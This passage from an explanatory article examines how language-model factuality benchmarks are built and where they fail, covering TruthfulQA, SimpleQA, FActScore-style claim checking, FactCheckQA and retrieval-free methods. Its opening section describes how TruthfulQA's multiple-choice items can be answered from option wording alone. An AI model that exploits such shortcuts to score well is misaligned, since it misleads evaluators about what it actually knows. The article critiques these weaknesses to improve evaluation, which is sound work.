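
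### Passing the test without the questions

A model can also score well for reasons unrelated to the references. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple procedure could in theory pick the right answer to 79.6% of the multiple-choice questions from the answer options alone. The procedure favours the odd one out and rules out any option that would make another option true as well, since only one can be correct. For instance, if Jesus turned water into wine, then it is possible to turn water into wine, so the first claim can't be the only right answer.

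Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) explain in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that they originally intended models to write their own answers. Their first multiple-choice version compared the probabilities a model gave to each option separately. Tricks such as picking the odd one out became possible when other people started showing models all the options at once. The new version prevents this by offering only two options per question.

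The two options still differ in wording. *Judging by the Cover*, a project from September 2026, trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as their length, how much they hedge and whether they open with a negation. The classifier distinguished true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy without using the questions. About 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones, so an answer that opens this way has about an 81% chance of being true (0.25 / (0.25 + 0.06)).

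This makes it more plausible that Alpaca, which became more truthful after fine-tuning on true TruthfulQA answers, had partly learned to reject a question's premise. Any probe or classifier trained on these answers could use the same shortcut.

The researchers then removed pairs of answers until the classifier did little better than chance, which left 476 of the 790 pairs. The ranking of 14 open-weight models stayed much the same (a correlation of 0.915), so differences between those models probably didn't depend mainly on these six features. Removing the pairs had a larger effect on trained classifiers. When the false answers had the wording typical of true ones, a classifier built on Llama 3.2 3B was right 27% of the time after training on the full set and 45% after training on the reduced set.

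### Short questions with one answer

OpenAI's SimpleQA avoids some of these problems because models write their own short answers. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes its 4,326 questions, each with a single answer that shouldn't change over time. One question is who received a particular engineering award in 2010.

One person wrote each question and answer and linked to a page that supported the answer. A question qualified only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. A second person answered the question independently. OpenAI kept the question only if the two people agreed and had found sources on at least two websites. This is weaker than requiring two independent sources, because one website may have copied the other.

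A third person answered 1,000 of the finished questions, and an automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. Wei and colleagues traced 28 of these errors to faults in the test and estimate that about 3% of the whole set is faulty. In some cases, reputable sources contradict each other. For example, History.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve.

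Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*. Most of the questions they removed weren't wrong. Many used the same source as another question or closely resembled one. The original set had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, for example. They removed another 809 because the source pages' publishers had restricted how AI developers could use their sites.

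They then checked the sources for the remaining 1,218 questions and removed 145 (12%) that were ambiguous or had conflicting sources. That rate is four times OpenAI's estimate. The two checks used different criteria, but the gap probably also arose because Haas and colleagues had been favouring questions that leading models got wrong. A model that gives the true answer still fails a question whose reference answer is false, so a search for difficult questions tends to collect faulty ones too.

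They also allowed a margin of error for many numerical answers. OpenAI's grader had marked a model wrong for saying that 8,333 UN Volunteers served in 2019, because the reference answer was 8,282. These changes and the removal of conflicting sources raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score from 54.0 to 58.4 without any change to the model. They then dropped the easiest questions, which lowered the score to 55.6.

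The F1 score here combines the share of all questions a model gets right with the share it gets right among those it attempts. The table shows results from September 2025, and newer models have since replaced these four.

| Model | F1 score | Right | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.6 | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 | 52.3 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o | 34.9 | 34.4% | 62.6% | 3.0% |
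| Claude Opus 4 | 28.3 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% |

Claude Opus 4 has the lowest F1 score of the four but gave by far the fewest false answers, so it would rank first for truthfulness and last for knowledge. Models with a search tool get almost every question right, so the test measures what a model remembers and is a poor measure of how well it does with web access.

### Checking one claim at a time

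A biography may contain dozens of claims that nobody anticipated, so a fixed list of answers is no use for scoring it. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual approach, in which a program splits the text into single claims, looks for evidence about each one and calculates the share that the evidence supports. FActScore (2023) uses a trusted source such as Wikipedia as its evidence, while SAFE (2024) searches the web.

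Suppose a model writes this about an imaginary scientist: "Marta Lind was a Danish chemist. Born in Aarhus in 1921, she studied in Copenhagen and won a national science prize in 1958." Everything is true except her birth year, which was 1912. The table shows how the score depends on the encyclopedia article about her.

| Claim | Complete, correct article | Article omits the prize | Article omits the prize and gives 1921 as her birth year |
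|---|---|---|---|
| She was Danish | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| She was a chemist | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| She was born in Aarhus | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| She was born in 1921 (false) | Not supported | Not supported | Supported |
| She studied in Copenhagen | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| She won the prize in 1958 | Supported | Not supported | Not supported |
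| Score | 83% | 67% | 83% |

When the article omits a true claim, the model loses a point for making it. In the last column, the score is back to 83%, which matches the actual share of true claims only because the article's error cancels out its omission. An evaluator who looked only at the total wouldn't notice that two of the six verdicts were wrong.

A web search could fill the gap if a local newspaper had reported the prize. But it could also find three websites that had copied the wrong birth year from the encyclopedia. SAFE therefore brings back the problem of weighing conflicting pages, and the language model that judges the evidence may give too much weight to repeated claims, as models did in the experiments with duplicated tables.

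The share of supported claims alone doesn't penalise a model for omissions. A biography that said only "Marta Lind was Danish" would score 100%, so evaluators also need to consider how many supported claims a text contains.

### Agreement with trusted publishers

Encyclopedias are less helpful for new or disputed claims. In *Trusted Source Alignment in Large Language Models*, Bashlovkina, Kuang and colleagues (2023) measured how much models agree with trusted publishers on such claims. They distinguished this agreement from truthfulness because trusted publishers also make mistakes.

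The FactCheckQA dataset contains 20,871 claims from articles by professional fact-checkers. It excludes claims that make no sense on their own, such as descriptions of a video. Of the claims included, 12,515 are labelled false, 1,710 are labelled true and 6,646 have other verdicts, such as a mixture of truth and falsehood.

For each clearly true or false claim, they told the model the date and country of the fact-check and asked whether the claim was true. Both details can matter. The claim that both female prime ministers had been Conservatives was true in Britain in 2019, but not in 2023. They then calculated a balanced accuracy:

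balanced accuracy = (share of true claims accepted + share of false claims rejected) / 2

The table shows results for three sizes of PaLM 2, a Google model. The last column, calculated from the numbers of true and false claims, shows why the evaluation didn't use ordinary accuracy.

| Model size | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Balanced accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
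| XXS | 5% | 96% | 51% | 85% |
| S | 67% | 77% | 72% | 76% |
| L | 83% | 77% | 80% | 78% |

The smallest model labeled almost every claim false. Since fact-checkers mostly write about false claims, it would have had the highest ordinary accuracy of the three models.

The wording of the prompt also changed the results. When the prompt began "I saw something today that claimed", the S model rejected 44% of the true claims, up from 33%. When the prompt stated a claim and requested a short article about it, the model accepted 90% of the false claims. A model can therefore agree with fact-checkers when asked a neutral question and still write misinformation on request.

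Someone also has to decide which publishers to trust. Bashlovkina and colleagues used fact-checkers that the International Fact-Checking Network had certified. The network assesses its members every year on principles such as non-partisanship, fairness and openness about their funding and methods. Like many of NewsGuard's criteria, these principles concern how a publisher works and don't measure how often its verdicts are right. The researchers acknowledge that a consensus among publishers would be a better basis than one organisation's certificate.

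### Contested questions

A critic might object that there is no neutral reference for contested questions, such as whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory, which Bashlovkina and colleagues mention. Whoever chooses the trusted publishers effectively chooses the answer, and a model could lose points for a view that later turns out to be right.

Evaluators can leave such questions out. SimpleQA does this by design, and a reader commenting on *Gaming TruthfulQA* recommended that any successor to TruthfulQA do the same, at least for contested and time-sensitive questions that nobody had considered deeply. This makes the reference answers more accurate, but evaluators then learn little from the score about how a model handles controversy.

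Another reply is that evaluators can judge sources by their record on once-disputed questions that evidence has since settled. Suppose publisher A answered 90 of 100 such questions correctly and publisher B answered 70 correctly. They now disagree on a new yes-or-no question. If both answers were equally likely beforehand and the publishers err independently, A's answer has a 79% chance of being right (0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7)). An evaluator could then use 79% as the reference and penalise a model whose confidence in A's answer is far higher or lower.

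This gives a reason for trusting A that doesn't depend on whether the evaluator likes A's conclusions. It works best when the settled questions resemble the new one, because a good record on election rumours is weak evidence of reliability on virology. Settled questions may also be easier than open ones, which would make both publishers look more reliable than they are. And people can dispute what counts as settled, as the CDC did by changing its page on autism. Evaluators could reduce that problem by choosing questions that a later event or public record has answered. The reply doesn't help with questions of value, such as whether a tax is fair, but a test of factual truthfulness doesn't need to include those.

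### Checking without documents

Finding and reading the evidence is usually the slowest part of checking a claim. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested whether a model could check claims without this step. They compared 18 methods on nine datasets, using three models with up to about 8 billion parameters. Most of the methods calculate a score from the model's probabilities or from its internal activations as it processes a claim, much as linear probes do.

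Their own method, INTRA, has three steps:

1. In each layer, it combines the activations for all the words in the claim into one list of numbers, giving some words more weight than others.
2. A linear classifier converts each layer's list into a probability that the claim is true.
3. A weighted sum combines the probabilities from the middle third of the layers, after a step that puts them on a common scale.

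The table gives averages over the nine datasets and three models, except in the first row, where a single larger model judged the claims. Each score is the chance that a method ranks a false claim as more doubtful than a true one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Asking GPT-4.1, without a search | 0.84 |
| Asking the model, with five search results in the prompt | 0.78 |
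| INTRA | 0.73 |
| Asking the model, without a search | 0.72 |
| Using the probability of the claim's wording | 0.69 |

INTRA matched the search-based method on Llama 3.1 and did worse on the other two models, but it needed only about a twentieth of the computing time. On average, it would rank a false claim above a true one 27% of the time. The methods did even worse on a collection of fact-checked claims in many languages. In Portuguese, for example, the best method scored only 0.59.

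Such a check could replace a search where speed matters more than certainty, for instance when choosing which of a thousand claims a person should look up, or when rewarding a model for accuracy during training. It can't verify claims about events after the model's training, and it gives the reader no document to inspect. If a misconception dominated the training corpus, the model's activations might represent it as true.

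INTRA can't replace reliable sources in an evaluation either, because the researchers needed labelled claims to train it and measure its accuracy. Human fact-checkers supplied some of those labels, and simple rules generated other claims from Wikipedia. For one dataset, a larger Llama model validated the claims using a method similar to FActScore. INTRA checks new claims without consulting documents, but it still depends on the documents behind those labels.

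### Training and scoring on the same source

Wikipedia is among the references for about 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. A reader commenting on *Gaming TruthfulQA* counted the sources listed in TruthfulQA and found that about 60% were Wikipedia. Developers also train models on Wikipedia.

Evaluators sometimes want this overlap. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a test in which Wikipedia must support every answer, because models have probably seen that text in training. This is a sensible way to measure how much a model remembers, but it is circular as a measure of truth, because the model's errors are no longer independent of the reference's.

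Suppose that 97% of the reference answers are true. A model that had memorised all of them would score 100%, although 3% of its answers were false. A second model, trained on better sources and right 99% of the time, would rank below it with a score of about 96%, because the evaluator would mark most of its corrections as errors.

Training and testing a model on the same source doesn't guarantee a high score, as Newman and colleagues' experiments with Wikipedia text showed. But their models were writing about new subjects, so they couldn't simply repeat the articles they had trained on. The risk of a misleading comparison is greatest when the test covers the same facts as the training text and the leading models are only a few points apart.

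Evaluators can look for errors in reference answers by investigating questions on which several good models give the same "wrong" answer, and by taking some references from original records instead of encyclopedias. For example, Nixon's service record would be a better reference for his retirement date than Wikipedia or History.com.
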